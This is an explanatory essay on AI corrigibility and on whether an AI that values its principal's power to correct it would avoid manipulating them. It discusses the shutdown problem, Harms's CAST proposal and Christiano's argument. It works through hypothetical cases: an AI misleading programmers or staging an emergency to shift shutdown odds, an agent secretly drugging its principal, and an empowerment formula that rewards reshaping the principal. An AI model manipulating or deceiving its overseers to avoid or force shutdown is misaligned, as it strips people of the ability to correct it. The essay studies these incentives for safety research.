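# Whether a corrigible AI would refrain from manipulating its principal

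## Corrigible agents and the ways they could influence a principal

In AI safety research, a corrigible agent is an AI system that helps the people in charge of it to correct it, change it or shut it down. Those people are its principal, which may be one person or a group such as a company's engineers. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion in response to a problem with goal-directed machines. Such a machine will usually achieve more of its goal if it stays switched on and the goal stays the same, so it has a reason to resist anyone who wants to turn it off or give it a different goal. It has that reason even if it knows that its programmers made a mistake, because it judges the corrected goal by how well it serves the old one.

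An agent can resist correction without tampering with its off switch, by influencing the person who would use it. For this reason, Soares and colleagues required that a corrigible agent not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and they listed this separately from the requirement to accept correction. There is disagreement about whether the separate requirement is necessary. An agent that really valued its principal's ability to correct it might avoid interfering with the principal's beliefs, preferences and choices without being told to.

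### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues studied correction in its crudest form, a button meant to stop the AI. In their model, the AI takes an action, observes whether the programmers press the button, and then takes a second action, which may be to shut down. Nobody expected to use such a button in a real system, but the model is simple enough for a reader to calculate the AI's incentives exactly.

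The agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to every course of events: a first action a₁, an observation o and a second action a₂. It picks the first action with the highest expected utility:

E[U; a₁] = Σₒ p(o; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o))

A₂(a₁, o) is the best second action after the first action a₁ and the observation o. The formula allows for manipulation through p(o; a₁), the probability of each observation given the AI's first action. The programmers' decision is part of that observation, so an agent that can change the probability of a button press will do so whenever that increases the sum.

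The obvious design gives the agent one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutdown, with a shutdown button determining which applies. This can give the agent an incentive to manipulate its programmers. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, and an honest status report leaves a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. Honesty then has an expected value of 5. If a misleading report reduces the value of normal work to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected value is 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, so the agent misleads them. If shutdown is instead worth 20, honesty has an expected value of 15. Staging an emergency that reduces the value of normal work to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 90% has an expected value of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20, or 18.9, so the agent stages the emergency.

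Soares and colleagues proved a general result. If the reward for shutdown is low enough, the agent will prefer an otherwise worse action that makes a press of the shutdown button less likely. If the reward is high enough, it will prefer an otherwise worse action that makes a press more likely. Because the button is meant to stop harmful behaviour, an agent eager for shutdown might do harm on purpose to get it pressed. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown, and they treat this kind of manipulation as a key challenge that their proposal has to overcome. In simple cases, a reward between the extremes can remove both incentives. This is the idea behind utility indifference, a design that gives the agent equal expected utility whether or not the programmers press the button.

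### The 2015 desiderata

*Corrigibility* contains two lists of requirements that differ on manipulation. The first defines corrigible reasoning in general. A corrigible agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or rewrites itself.

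The second list sets conditions on the utility function in the shutdown problem:

1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It must not give the agent an incentive to prevent a press.
3. It must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It must favour building sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
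5. In all other respects the agent should pursue its normal goal.

The first list has a separate entry for manipulation, but the second covers it only through conditions 2 and 3, and only where it relates to the button. An agent could satisfy both conditions and still lie to its programmers for another purpose, such as getting a larger budget.

Much of the later formal work starts from the second list. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for converting a goal into one that accepts updates, and claims to meet the first three conditions and the last, with an extension for the fourth. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) leaves non-deception out of scope and drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent may do well to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. That seems right, since a truthful warning that leads the principal to press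 the shutdown button is a form of influence few principals would want to forbid. Innocent behavior can also make a press less likely. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that takes extra care to make a new subsystem corrigible may reassure its programmers, who are then less likely to press the button. So a change in the probability of a press is not enough to show manipulation.

### Rules and derived properties

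If the definition of "corrigible" rules out manipulation, a corrigible AI trivially refrains from it, but that doesn't show how to build one. The question is substantive only if corrigibility is defined more narrowly, as the disposition to help the principal correct, modify or shut down the agent. A designer can then add a rule against manipulation alongside the agent's other goals, or the agent may avoid manipulation because its goal gives it reason to.

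The simplest rule is to subtract a penalty for deception from the agent's utility. Soares and colleagues thought this generally unsatisfactory. The agent still gains if its programmers hold a convenient false belief, so it has a reason to look for ways to produce that belief that fall outside the written definition of deception. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted a design in which the incentive never arises. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four colleagues worked, defines corrigible agents as those with "no incentives to manipulate, resist, or deceive their operators".

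*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) makes a more careful stipulation by ranking the rules above the task. It gives an agent five separate utility terms, weighted so that the agent can't trade a safety term for better results on the task. In order of priority, they are deference to the human, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact, and ordinary usefulness. The truthfulness term is +1 if every sentence the agent utters is true of the world and of its own observations, and −1 otherwise. This stops the agent from lying to improve its task performance, but a one-sided selection of true sentences also scores +1. The low-impact term can catch some of these cases, since one version of it penalises any move that changes the chance of a shutdown. Detecting changes in what the person wants, or in what they believe about other matters, would require a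 further measure. The proofs cover the quantities Nayebi defined, and a subtler influence could leave all of them unchanged.

A derived property, by contrast, covers cases that nobody thought to list, but it fails wherever the derivation fails. A shopkeeper who is honest only because regular customers bring in the profit needs no list of forbidden tricks, but has no reason to be honest with a tourist who will never come back. Similarly, an agent that avoids manipulation only because of its goal may stop avoiding it if the goal differs slightly from the one in the argument, or if the argument holds only in ordinary circumstances. A capable optimiser makes the second problem worse, since it will tend to find unusual circumstances if they score well.

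### Four routes of influence

In this debate, manipulation means influencing a person's beliefs, preferences or choices in a way that takes control away from that person. People disagree about exactly where it begins, but the ways an agent might influence someone are easier to tell apart.

A corrigible agent could influence its principal by changing the principal's beliefs. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can lie about the weather or bring up real, recent plane crashes. The crash example comes from *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023). A ban on false statements is too weak to prevent this kind of influence, because the friend hears nothing untrue and still comes away with a distorted idea of the risk.

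Influence on preferences changes what a person wants. A cigarette advertisement can make a teenager want to smoke without containing any false claims about cigarettes. Correcting the teenager's beliefs about cigarettes afterwards may not remove that desire.

An agent can also interfere with a principal's choices without changing their beliefs or preferences, by pressuring them or blocking an option. For example, some subscriptions take one click to start but an hour on the phone to cancel. The customer still knows what the service is worth and wants to leave, but leaving is difficult. Carroll and colleagues treat the extreme case, in which only one acceptable option remains, as coercion, and distinguish it from manipulation because the victim's ability to reason is intact. Soares and colleagues use "manipulative" more broadly, to include physically preventing someone from pressing the shutdown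 button. The broader usage fits this subject better, because a principal loses control of the correction whether the agent deceives them or keeps them from reaching the button.

The last way to influence someone is to change their capacity to decide. A host who keeps refilling a guest's glass before the guest signs a contract lowers that capacity, while a friend who teaches the guest to read contracts raises it. A corrigible agent can hardly avoid this kind of influence, because its principal must understand it to correct it. It can't really avoid the other kinds entirely either. Carroll and colleagues point out that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that some systems exist to do so, such as software that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises, which would be useless if it left the student's beliefs unchanged.

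Shaping the person who decides is also a larger influence than persuading them on a single decision. Suppose an assistant convinces an engineer to put off tonight's shutdown until a backup has finished. Whether or not the argument is good, the engineer's standards haven't changed, and in the morning the engineer can check the backup and conclude that the assistant was wrong. Suppose instead that over a year the assistant praises patience and makes every shutdown feel like a failure, until the engineer no longer likes to shut anything down. Each message might be unobjectionable on its own, but together they change the person who will make all the later decisions, including whether the assistant's influence was acceptable. This kind of influence takes time. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system, the software that chooses what a user sees next, cannot make anyone addicted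 in one step, but a capable system optimising over many steps could attempt it.

The three-step model includes only one human decision, so it is of little use for studying slow change. Soares and colleagues do mention, however, that an agent could have an incentive to modify its programmers to change how likely they are to shut it down. In that example, the programmers are an obstacle to some other goal, but shaping the principal can also serve a goal more directly. If the agent's objective depends on the principal, for instance on how satisfied the principal is, then the agent can raise its score just by changing the principal's values, beliefs or habits.

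### Corrigibility as a single target

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has made the most direct attempt to derive non-manipulation from an AI's goal. His proposal, corrigibility as a single target (CAST), is to build an AI whose only final goal is to be corrigible. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding objective is to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. Asked to maximise a company's profits, such an AI would first ask about the timeframe and acceptable methods, offer to flag harm to outsiders, and make sure the principal could change or halt the project at any time. Corrigibility has to be the only final goal because a second one, such as curing a disease, would bring back the incentive to stay switched on. Potham and Harms say this AI would not deceive or manipulate, but they treat this as part of how it accepts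 correction, not as a separate goal. In *0. CAST*, a summary of the proposal, Harms prefers the single target even to a balanced set of desiderata that includes some of the properties corrigibility produces.

In this proposal, a person has power to the degree that their values, through their actions, determine what happens. Someone who wants a window open and opens it has power over the window, provided they could also have kept it shut had they preferred that. Power does not guarantee welfare, since people can use it badly. Empowerment is how much the AI's policy raises the principal's expected power compared with a null policy, under which the AI does nothing. Harms holds that manipulation takes power away, so an agent devoted to empowerment would have reason to avoid it. But power is defined in terms of the principal's values, so the objective depends on the principal, whom the agent can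 change.

Does it follow that an AI that values its principal's power to correct it won't manipulate the principal? If this follows when the goal is stated in words, does it still follow when someone writes the goal as a formula for a machine to maximise?

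## The case that valuing correction rules out manipulation

Harms defined corrigibility in plain English before trying any mathematics. He proposes that an agent is corrigible when it robustly acts to empower its principal to freely fix the agent's flaws, especially in ways that avoid problems the principal did not foresee. The flaws can be in the agent's structure (such as its memory or software), its thoughts, or its actions and their consequences. Harms calls something a flaw when a person judges it, by their own values, to be worse than it could have been. For example, a stain on a carpet is a flaw to someone who wants a clean carpet, and they fix it by cleaning the carpet.

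### Harms's derivation

In its strongest form, the argument from this definition runs as follows:

1. The agent's only final goal is that its principal can freely fix its flaws.
2. To fix a flaw, the principal has to notice it, judge by their own values that it is a flaw, decide what to do, and carry out the decision.
3. Deception stops the principal from noticing. Pressure and physical interference stop them from carrying out a decision. Steering their judgement replaces their view of what counts as a flaw with the agent's view.
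4. All of these therefore defeat the agent's own goal.
5. The agent has no second goal that could make the loss worthwhile. It values survival and resources only insofar as they help the principal correct it.
6. The agent regards itself as possibly flawed. If it believes it has found a case where manipulation would do good, that belief may be one of the mistakes the principal needs to be free to correct.

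If the argument works, valuing correction guards against manipulation that obedience permits. In one of Harms's examples, a principal orders an obedient agent to shut down, and the agent would rather stay on. The agent has several reasonable ways to check that it has understood the order, and some of them would lead the principal to withdraw the order. It can choose one of those without breaking any instruction, but an agent that wants the principal to be in control has a reason not to.

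Harms added the word "freely" to signal that an agent which controls its principal, secretly or openly, is not corrigible. In his usage, people do something freely when nothing outside them constrains them. Constraints include handcuffs, outside manipulation of a person's values, and control over their thinking that hides certain outcomes from them. But if "freely" already excludes manipulation, the derivation's first step assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. To avoid this circularity, the principal's power to fix flaws has to exclude manipulation without help from that word.

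### Manipulation as disempowerment

Harms tries to show that valuing correction rules out manipulation. Killing or imprisoning someone leaves them unable to choose. Blocking their path, drowning out a conversation with noise or shining a light in their eyes does the same thing on a smaller scale, and he is willing to call all of this manipulation. He then imagines a person and a robot moving around a grid of tiles. The person plants flags wherever they like, so the robot might be in the way on any tile. A rule against violence wouldn't keep the robot out of the way, so it has to work out where the person is going and move aside. It could also do nothing, which would leave the person no worse off than if the robot didn't exist, but it loses that option once it has work to do.

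Harms treats a false belief as another kind of obstacle, and a true statement can be one too if it distracts the listener from something they would otherwise have considered. An agent that talks to people therefore has to guess what they are trying to think about, and at least avoid making that harder. Harms concludes that manipulation and empowerment are something like opposites, and even suggests that "manipulation", as he uses the word, is a synonym for disempowerment. In this sense, blocking someone from harming themselves is still manipulation, even if they end up better off.

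The comparison with obstacles works well for deception. A traveller who believes a lie that a bridge is closed is as stuck as one who finds a barrier across it. The comparison works less well for changes to preferences. Harms notes that psychological manipulation can change what people want. A changed desire doesn't block anything, though. If an agent makes the traveller want to stay at home, every road is still open and the traveller gets what they want. Whether they have lost any power depends on how it is measured, especially on whether the measure uses their old values or their new ones.

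Harms also claims that the wish to empower the principal outweighs the agent's instrumental drives, such as self-preservation. A CAST agent generally prefers to stay on, because it can help its principal more when it is running, and it should defend itself against outsiders. But these drives only serve the goal of empowering the principal, so they give the agent no reason to sacrifice that goal. Similarly, someone who works to pay for their children's education has a reason to keep the job, but not to spend the education fund on keeping it.

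To illustrate the priority, Harms sketches a scoring rule for the shutdown problem. The agent earns 100 points for following the principal's commands, but it always scores better by shutting down than by manipulating the principal. An agent with a strong enough aversion to manipulation therefore won't manipulate anyone to survive, but the sketch doesn't show that empowerment supplies this aversion, because Harms wrote it into the rule explicitly. Harms says that the sketch is not a full proposal and that manipulation is hard to define. Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can define it without an account of human values.

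The priority might also not survive training. A system learning to be competent learns to protect itself from interference, and it could come to protect itself from its principal too. Harms considers this perhaps the best argument against his proposal. In an interview with podcast host Wilbin, he called the approach "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing AI development would be much wiser.

### Christiano's argument from present preferences

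Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in a 2017 essay. He describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. Some of those preferences are about the agent itself, since people want their AI to turn off when they press the button and don't want it to lie to them. An agent that serves people's preferences will serve these too. If people are generally unhappy with how corrigible it is, it must have misunderstood what they want. Christiano thinks this requires no special machinery, since the agent turns off because its overseer prefers that.

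One version of such an agent chooses actions by predicting how happy the overseer would be with each one. Christiano thinks that if this agent considered an action because it would mislead the overseer, the agent could easily predict that the overseer would object. He argues that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing a plan that does, and that the agent's predictions should improve as it becomes more capable. His claim is mainly about situations like those the agent met in training, and he treats reliability elsewhere as a separate problem.

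Christiano doesn't make the same claim for an agent that shares its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. A slight difference in values would make such an agent and its overseer adversaries. Serving the overseer's short-term preferences is supposed to avoid this, because they include a preference for being able to correct the agent's other mistakes.

Harms's argument requires that manipulation reduce the principal's power to correct the agent, whether or not the principal minds. Christiano's argument instead requires that people object to manipulation and that the agent know they do, so it doesn't depend on anyone losing power.

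A manager might enjoy flattery from an AI assistant and want more of it, even though it makes him less inclined to look for the assistant's mistakes. Christiano's agent might flatter him, while Harms's agent has a reason to stop. An assistant might also be able to secretly make the manager more alert, and so better at catching its errors, though he would be furious if he found out. Christiano's agent can predict the fury and so refrains, but Harms's agent needs some other reason to refrain.

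Harms doubts that corrigibility will be robust if it depends on serving preferences. He imagines an agent that overestimates how much people value happiness. People would want to hear about the error, but by the agent's standard, correcting it would make people in the future less happy. Harms sees no guarantee that their preference for correction would outweigh that loss. Christiano's essay contains a partial answer. An agent that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly can still know that the overseer wants it to understand them better, so it has a reason to help. Harms's example is also less damaging than it first appears, because it relies on the agent caring about the happiness of future people, which is the kind of long-term aim Christiano was trying to exclude.

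Gradual failure is harder to dismiss. An agent that acts only on today's preferences gains nothing by changing tomorrow's, but it can still change them by accident, through a long series of actions that the overseer approves one at a time. The assistant that praised patience for a year, until the engineer no longer liked to shut anything down, might have had its actions approved every day. Seth Herd's version of the approach also relies on present wishes, so it must address the same possibility.

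### Cora and Prince

Harms explains his idea through short stories about a corrigible agent called Cora and her principal, Prince. The stories show what he thinks such an agent would do, but he doesn't offer them as a method for building one.

In one story, Cora is tidying up and throws away a crumpled piece of paper from Prince's desk. When Prince angrily asks whether she threw away his notes, she says she did and offers to explain her reasoning in case that helps him correct her. When he asks whether she also crumpled the paper, she truthfully says no. The argument is most convincing here because Prince can't correct a mistake he doesn't know about, and an agent that wants correction gains nothing from a lie that spares it the blame.

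In a harder case, Cora comes to believe she has strong evidence against Prince's religion, and she expects that hearing it might make him depressed or less able to function. Telling him may damage his capacity to make decisions, but keeping quiet would leave him with a belief she thinks is false. She asks him how, in the abstract, she should handle information of this kind. He tells her to ask a trusted friend of his whether there is a good way to pass it on without harming him. She would have told him directly if he had asked her to.

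This answer follows from the aim of keeping Prince in charge. A rule against false statements wouldn't produce it, since silence wouldn't break that rule. Prince's control is still incomplete, because he answers an abstract question without knowing what it concerns, and Cora decides how much the question reveals.

The story that matters most for manipulation is about alcohol. Prince likes to get drunk on Friday nights. While he is drunk he is less able to correct Cora, and in the long run he is more likely to become ill or die. She considers three options:

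1. Ignore the habit.
2. Suggest that he stop, and offer him a drug she has discovered that would remove his desire for alcohol.
3. Drug him without asking, and then either tell him or keep it secret.

Cora doesn't expect either of the first two options to change his behaviour. She suspects that if she drugged him, he would later believe the change was for the better, whether or not she told him. Drugging him would immediately give him more power, since he would be sober on Fridays and probably live longer. Harms acknowledges this and calls the option tempting.

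Cora rejects the option anyway. She knows that actions like this often have bad indirect consequences. It also raises difficult philosophical questions, isn't a straightforward way to empower anyone, and might shift power from Prince to her. She is naturally cautious, so she suggests that he stop drinking and offers him the drug. He refuses, as she expected, and tells her to be even more averse to changing his values without his consent.

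Cora does try to influence Prince by offering him a drug that would change what he wants. But she doesn't make the change without asking him, and she doesn't treat his expected approval afterwards as permission.

### Empowerment and caution

Harms argues that manipulation defeats the agent's goal because it makes the principal less able to correct the agent. But secretly drugging Prince would make him more able to correct Cora, because when he is sober he is better at noticing her mistakes and acting on them. The drug also doesn't obviously distort his judgement of anything she does except the drugging itself, so the basic argument doesn't forbid it. Having a single goal makes matters worse, because Cora has no separate concern for Prince's dignity or privacy that might hold her back.

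Harms acknowledges that an agent which simply aims to empower people would not be corrigible. He fears that a superintelligence with that goal might remove his love of lazy Sunday afternoons because that love makes him weaker. He would then have the power to restore it, but might no longer want to. If empowerment alone would permit this, something else must explain Cora's refusal.

Cora's caution is one possible reason for her to refuse. The risk of an unwanted side effect is a good reason, but it weakens as the agent learns more. A doctor who won't prescribe a new drug because nobody knows what it does to the liver may prescribe it once the trials are finished. A more capable Cora might be able to predict all the consequences and find none that would reduce Prince's power. Harms can reply that she should distrust her own confidence, as the last step of the derivation says, but the same distrust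 applies to cleaning the house, which she does anyway. She could treat the drug differently because its effects are large or hard to reverse, but then a mild drug that wears off in a week would be much easier to justify.

Another story helps to separate caution from empowerment. Armed men come to the door looking for Prince. Cora considers changing what the men care about but rejects this as too high-impact. Her restraint comes from caution, because the men aren't her principal and she has no goal of empowering them. She does mislead them, without telling an outright lie, and then reports the conversation to Prince. Caution is therefore enough to stop her from altering the men's desires but not from deceiving them. Her goal of empowering Prince rules out deceiving him, but she leaves his desires alone partly out of the same caution about wider effects. The protection that follows from this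 goal covers only her principal, so everyone else has to rely on Cora's caution and on whatever Prince tells her to do.

Cora's worry about gaining power over Prince is a better reason not to drug him, because it applies even if she fully understands the drug. If she decides what Prince wants on Friday nights, her judgement has replaced his. But this counts as a loss of power for Prince only if we judge it by the values he had before she drugged him. By the values he has afterwards, he gets exactly what he wants. The instruction to empower the principal doesn't specify which values to use.

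The loss may also be too small to deter the agent. Prince would lose control over one desire but gain control over many other things, including how he spends the extra sober evenings and years of life. An agent that adds up his power might accept that exchange. To refuse it reliably, the agent would have to treat a person's control over their own values as something it may not trade, or give that control a very large weight. The argument would need to add one of these requirements.

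Cora's goal also gives her an interest in other parts of Prince's life. In a story that Harms lists among the downsides of corrigibility, she follows Prince around while he is trying to relax, because she wants him to pay attention to her and correct her flaws. She stops only when he explains that he needs rest to correct her well. In another, she believes that the needs of poor people distract him, so she looks for ways to make money to meet those needs and free his attention. Making him care less about the poor would free the same attention more easily. If she may not do that, the reason must be something other than her wish for more of his attention.

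Cora can also change Prince without trying to. As she takes over the physical work in the house, he stops exercising and spends more time indoors. She considers each task on its own and raises the problem only after he has become less happy and healthy. Even if an agent has no reason to manipulate its principal, it can still harm the principal in ways it fails to notice.

### One concept or a list of properties

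Harms would reject the choice between empowerment and caution. In his view, corrigibility is a single, simple concept that gives rise to honesty, obedience, caution and non-manipulation. "Empower the principal" and "treat yourself as a flawed tool" are two attempts to describe this concept, and he calls his own definition a guess. If empowerment seems to permit the secret drugging, that description is incomplete, and the concept may still forbid it. He compares building corrigibility one property at a time to making an animal's organs separately and then putting them together. A half-finished animal would be dead even if a whole one could live.

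As a test, he asks readers whether they could predict what Cora would do in a new situation, and whether their predictions would match those of other people who claim to understand corrigibility. He also asks whether an alien civilisation might have the same idea.

One reader replied that the stories show why each property is useful, but not that the properties belong together. This objection is serious by CAST's own standards. If adding a second goal to corrigibility is dangerous, a designer needs to know where corrigibility ends to avoid mistaking a second goal for part of it. The reader would start with the most basic requirements, such as shutting down on command, and add others to fill the gaps. On this view, corrigibility is a modifier that designers can apply to many goals, as in *Corrigibility Transformation*.

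Harms thinks that filling gaps this way would fail for manipulation in particular. If an AI cared only about remaining easy to shut down, and its designers then trained it not to manipulate people, it might learn to imitate non-manipulation to protect its existing goal, then start manipulating people once this was no longer risky. But he concedes that his own stories have a similar weakness as training material. An AI trained on them would first memorise particular responses and then acquire a mixture of separate aims, which would merge into one only with luck. So even if Harms is right that corrigibility is a single concept, an AI that learned from these examples might still end up with a list of separate aims.

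Other people want a list of specific principles as a precaution. Another reader asked what would happen if an AI killed the reader's parents because this somehow made it more corrigible. An online encyclopedia article that Harms and Christiano both attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, suggests that there may be a simple core but warns against relying on it without more specific principles. Harms thinks this is backwards, because an agent with several final goals will trade them against each other and so might accept a little manipulation in return for, say, keeping its actions more local. Christiano gives roughly even odds that there is a clean concept people can state in advance and use to analyse AI systems. His own argument relies on people's objections to being manipulated, so it doesn't depend on such a concept.

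The claim that corrigibility is one concept doesn't settle the drinking case. Harms based Cora's refusal on his own sense of what a corrigible agent would do, so the refusal isn't evidence that non-manipulation follows from valuing correction. Agreement among readers would be weak evidence too, since most people agree on how a polite guest behaves even though politeness may be a collection of customs. A more informative test would be to give people only the stories about honesty, obedience and shutdown, then ask what Cora would do about Prince's drinking. If they reliably predicted that she would refuse to drug him, and for the same reason, that would support Harms's view that the properties have a common source. If some predicted that she would drug him because a sober Prince could correct her more easily, then leaving his desires alone would look like a separate requirement.

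## How an empowerment objective can reward reshaping the principal

In 2024, alongside the stories about Cora, Harms published a mathematical definition of empowering someone. He warned that it was almost certainly wrong in places, and he discarded it in 2025 after finding that a minus sign in it could reward terrible outcomes. The definition is still useful for testing the argument that valuing correction rules out manipulation. Anyone who writes such a formula also has to decide which of Prince's values count.

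### Values, actions and outcomes

Harms describes a person called Alice and divides her world into four parts:

- Her values, v, are a function that gives each possible outcome a number. Higher numbers mean she likes the outcome more.
- Her action, a, is something she does deliberately, such as ordering a meal.
- The domain, d, is the part of the world in question, such as what she ends up eating.
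- The environment, x, is everything that comes before her values, including her genes, any brainwashing and the AI's policy.

The environment influences Alice's values, her action, and the domain. Her values influence her action, which influences the domain. Her values can also influence the domain without any deliberate action, because her face may show what she wants. P(A | x, v) is the probability of each action given the environment and her values, and P(D | x, v, a) is the probability of each outcome given the environment, her values, and her action.

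Harms assumes that every set of values has a nonzero probability in every environment, and that every action has a nonzero probability under every set of values. Even a thoroughly brainwashed Alice might want anything, so it always makes sense to ask what would happen if she wanted something else. The AI's policy is part of the environment, so the AI can affect what Alice wants, how she acts on it and what happens as a result.

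### Local power

Harms first tried to measure Alice's power by comparing what she gets when she acts with what she gets when she does nothing. This fails if an AI watches her face and, as soon as she does anything, rearranges the world to suit her. She would count as powerful because she gets much more by acting than by doing nothing, even though it makes no difference which action she picks.

He fixed this by letting Alice's action and her face express different values. Her local power in environment x with values v is:

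localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

where v′ ~ Q.

E means the average, and ~ means "drawn at random from". Q is a probability distribution over the values a person could have, and v′ is one set of values drawn from it. In the case that leads to outcome d, Alice acts on her own values v while her face expresses v′, so her action a follows P(A | x, v) and the outcome follows P(D | x, v′, a). In the case that leads to d′, her action and her face both express v′, so her action follows P(A | x, v′) instead. Both outcomes are scored using her own values v, so the difference is how much she gains by acting on her own values.

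Harms illustrates this with Alice, a queen whose servants bring her meals. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Under Q, each food's value is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100.

Suppose her servants are careless and bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. She then gets pizza in 64.5% of meals and each of the other foods in 17.75%, so her meals are worth 44.5 to her on average. If her orders came from random values, she would get each food equally often, and her meals would be worth about 13.3 on average. Her local power is the difference, about 31. With perfect servants, her meals are worth 70 on average, so her local power rises to 56.7, which Harms gives as about 56.

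Now suppose the servants read her desires from her face, always bring her favourite food and ignore her orders. She gets pizza at every meal, which is worth 80 to her, but her local power is 0 because her orders change nothing. This is a strength of the definition, because an AI that gives people exactly what they want but won't take instructions gets no reward for it.

### Power and empowerment

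Local power has a weakness as a goal for an AI because it depends on Alice's current values, which the AI can change. Suppose the AI makes her a pizza fanatic who values pizza at 100 and the other foods at −100. With perfect servants and the same ordering habits, her local power doubles from 56.7 to 113.3 just because she now cares more about what she eats.

Harms avoids this by averaging local power over all the values in Q:

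power(x) = E[localPower(x, v)], where v ~ Q

Here v no longer stands for what Alice actually wants. Her power is how well her actions would serve her across the whole range of things she might want. For a policy π and the null policy π₀, empowerment is then:

empowerment(π) = E[power(x) | π] − E[power(x) | π₀]

The null policy's term is the same whatever the AI does, so subtracting it only changes what counts as zero. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore ranks its options exactly as it would if it maximised expected power.

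Harms didn't calculate Alice's average power, but it follows from his definition. Across all the values in Q, her favourite of the three foods is worth 50 on average, the middle one 0 and the least favourite −50. A meal chosen without regard to her values is worth 0. If she gets her favourite with probability p, and otherwise gets the other two equally often, then:

power = 50p − 50 × (1 − p)/2 = 75p − 25

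Her power is 50 if she always gets her favourite food, and 0 if she gets it a third of the time, as she would by chance. The formula depends only on how reliably she would get her favourite food, whatever it happened to be, so her love of pizza doesn't appear in it.

### Actual and possible values

Harms decided against using the real probabilities of Alice having each set of values as Q, because that would give the AI a reason to change her values. If Alice's values are certain, v and v′ are always identical, so it makes no difference which of them her order comes from. Her power is then 0, even if she always orders her favourite food and gets it. If her values are equally likely to be anything on the scale, and she still always orders her favourite food and gets it, her power is about 50. The AI could therefore raise her power from 0 to about 50 by making her values random.

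The AI could increase Alice's power further by making her values extreme as well as random. If she is equally likely to value pizza at 100 and broccoli at −100, or the other way round, with cake at 0 in both cases, her power is 100. The AI can also have an incentive to make her values less random. If her power is negative, for instance because her servants deliberately bring the wrong food, the AI could raise it to 0 by fixing her values so firmly that no others were likely.

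Harms therefore fixes Q in advance, which matters because the AI then can't change Q by changing Alice. He gives simpler sets of values a higher probability, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. Equal probabilities work for three foods, but most real cases involve infinitely many possible value functions.

With a fixed Q, the AI neither gains nor loses by turning Alice from a pizza lover into a broccoli lover, because p stays the same. Suppose a better kitchen would raise p from 90% to 92%, while a food supplement that makes Alice more alert would raise it to 93% but, as a side effect, make her hate pizza and crave broccoli. The kitchen gives her a power of 44 and the supplement gives her 44.75, so an agent that maximizes only empowerment gives her the supplement.

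Harms saw this problem, so he multiplied empowerment by a value-similarity factor that falls as the principal's values move away from what they would be under the null policy.

Ignoring the principal's actual values has an advantage too. Harms considers an AI that is almost certain its principal wants it to shut down. The AI helps her express what she wants and shuts down only when she tells it to, because once shut down it couldn't respond if she asked for something else. A corrigible agent should wait for her decision in this way instead of acting on its own prediction. But this agent waits only because its objective ignores her actual wishes, and for the same reason the objective doesn't penalize changing them.

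### A clearer menu or a different Alice

Changing what Alice wants earns the AI nothing in itself, but changing how reliably her actions express her wants does pay. Suppose her servants are perfect, but she still orders the wrong food 10% of the time. The AI can give her a clearer menu, which halves her mistakes, or turn her into a person who never orders anything but her favourite. Harms didn't work through this case, but his definition gives these figures:

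| What the AI does | Orders (favourite / each other food) | Average power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% / 5% | 42.5 | 0 |
| Gives her a clearer menu | 95% / 2.5% | 46.25 | 3.75 |
| Remakes her so that she never misorders | 100% / 0% | 50 | 7.5 |

An agent that cares only about empowerment prefers to remake her, since this is worth twice as much as the menu.

Part of this incentive is intentional. Harms points out that an AI can empower people by strengthening the link between their values and actions, for example by giving them a way to put their values into words. People who can say clearly what they want are also better at correcting an AI. But the agent gets the same reward whether it improves the available options or the person choosing among them.

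The model also treats every departure from Alice's favourite food as an error. A real person might order cake because a friend wants to share it, because she is bored with pizza or because she can't make up her mind. She might want help with her indecision, but she probably wouldn't want the AI to remove her boredom or her habit of going along with friends. Making her perfectly predictable would remove all three, and each removal would count as an improvement in the model.

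The same calculation applies to Prince's drinking. Suppose he gives Cora one order every evening, choosing among three options in the same way as Alice. He picks the option he most wants 95% of the time when he is sober, but only 60% of the time on Fridays, when he is drunk. Over a week he averages 90%, which gives him a power of 42.5. If Cora secretly drugged him so that he no longer wanted to drink, his power would rise to 46.25. So an agent that cared only about empowerment would drug him, which Cora rejected.

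The calculation covers only his evening orders. If the domain also included whether he wants to drink, drugging him regardless of his wishes would reduce his power over that outcome, though gains elsewhere might still outweigh the loss.

If the AI improved the menu until Alice never made mistakes, it would gain nothing by remaking her. But it would have no reason to prefer improving the menu to remaking her, so its choice would depend on which was easier. Some causes of error are also hard to fix from outside. A better menu might help someone who misreads it, but it is unlikely to help someone who is drunk.

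### Pressure on choices

A reader asked Harms why the AI wouldn't manipulate people's actions while leaving their values alone. Some orders are easier to fill than others, so the AI might gain by getting Alice to order pizza every time.

Harms replied that forcing everyone to order pizza would leave them with no power. If Alice orders pizza whatever she wants, her order is the same whether it comes from v or v′, so E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)] = 0. Power depends on a causal link from values to actions, and this kind of force removes that link. The definition therefore penalises the crudest way to manipulate choices without a separate rule against it.

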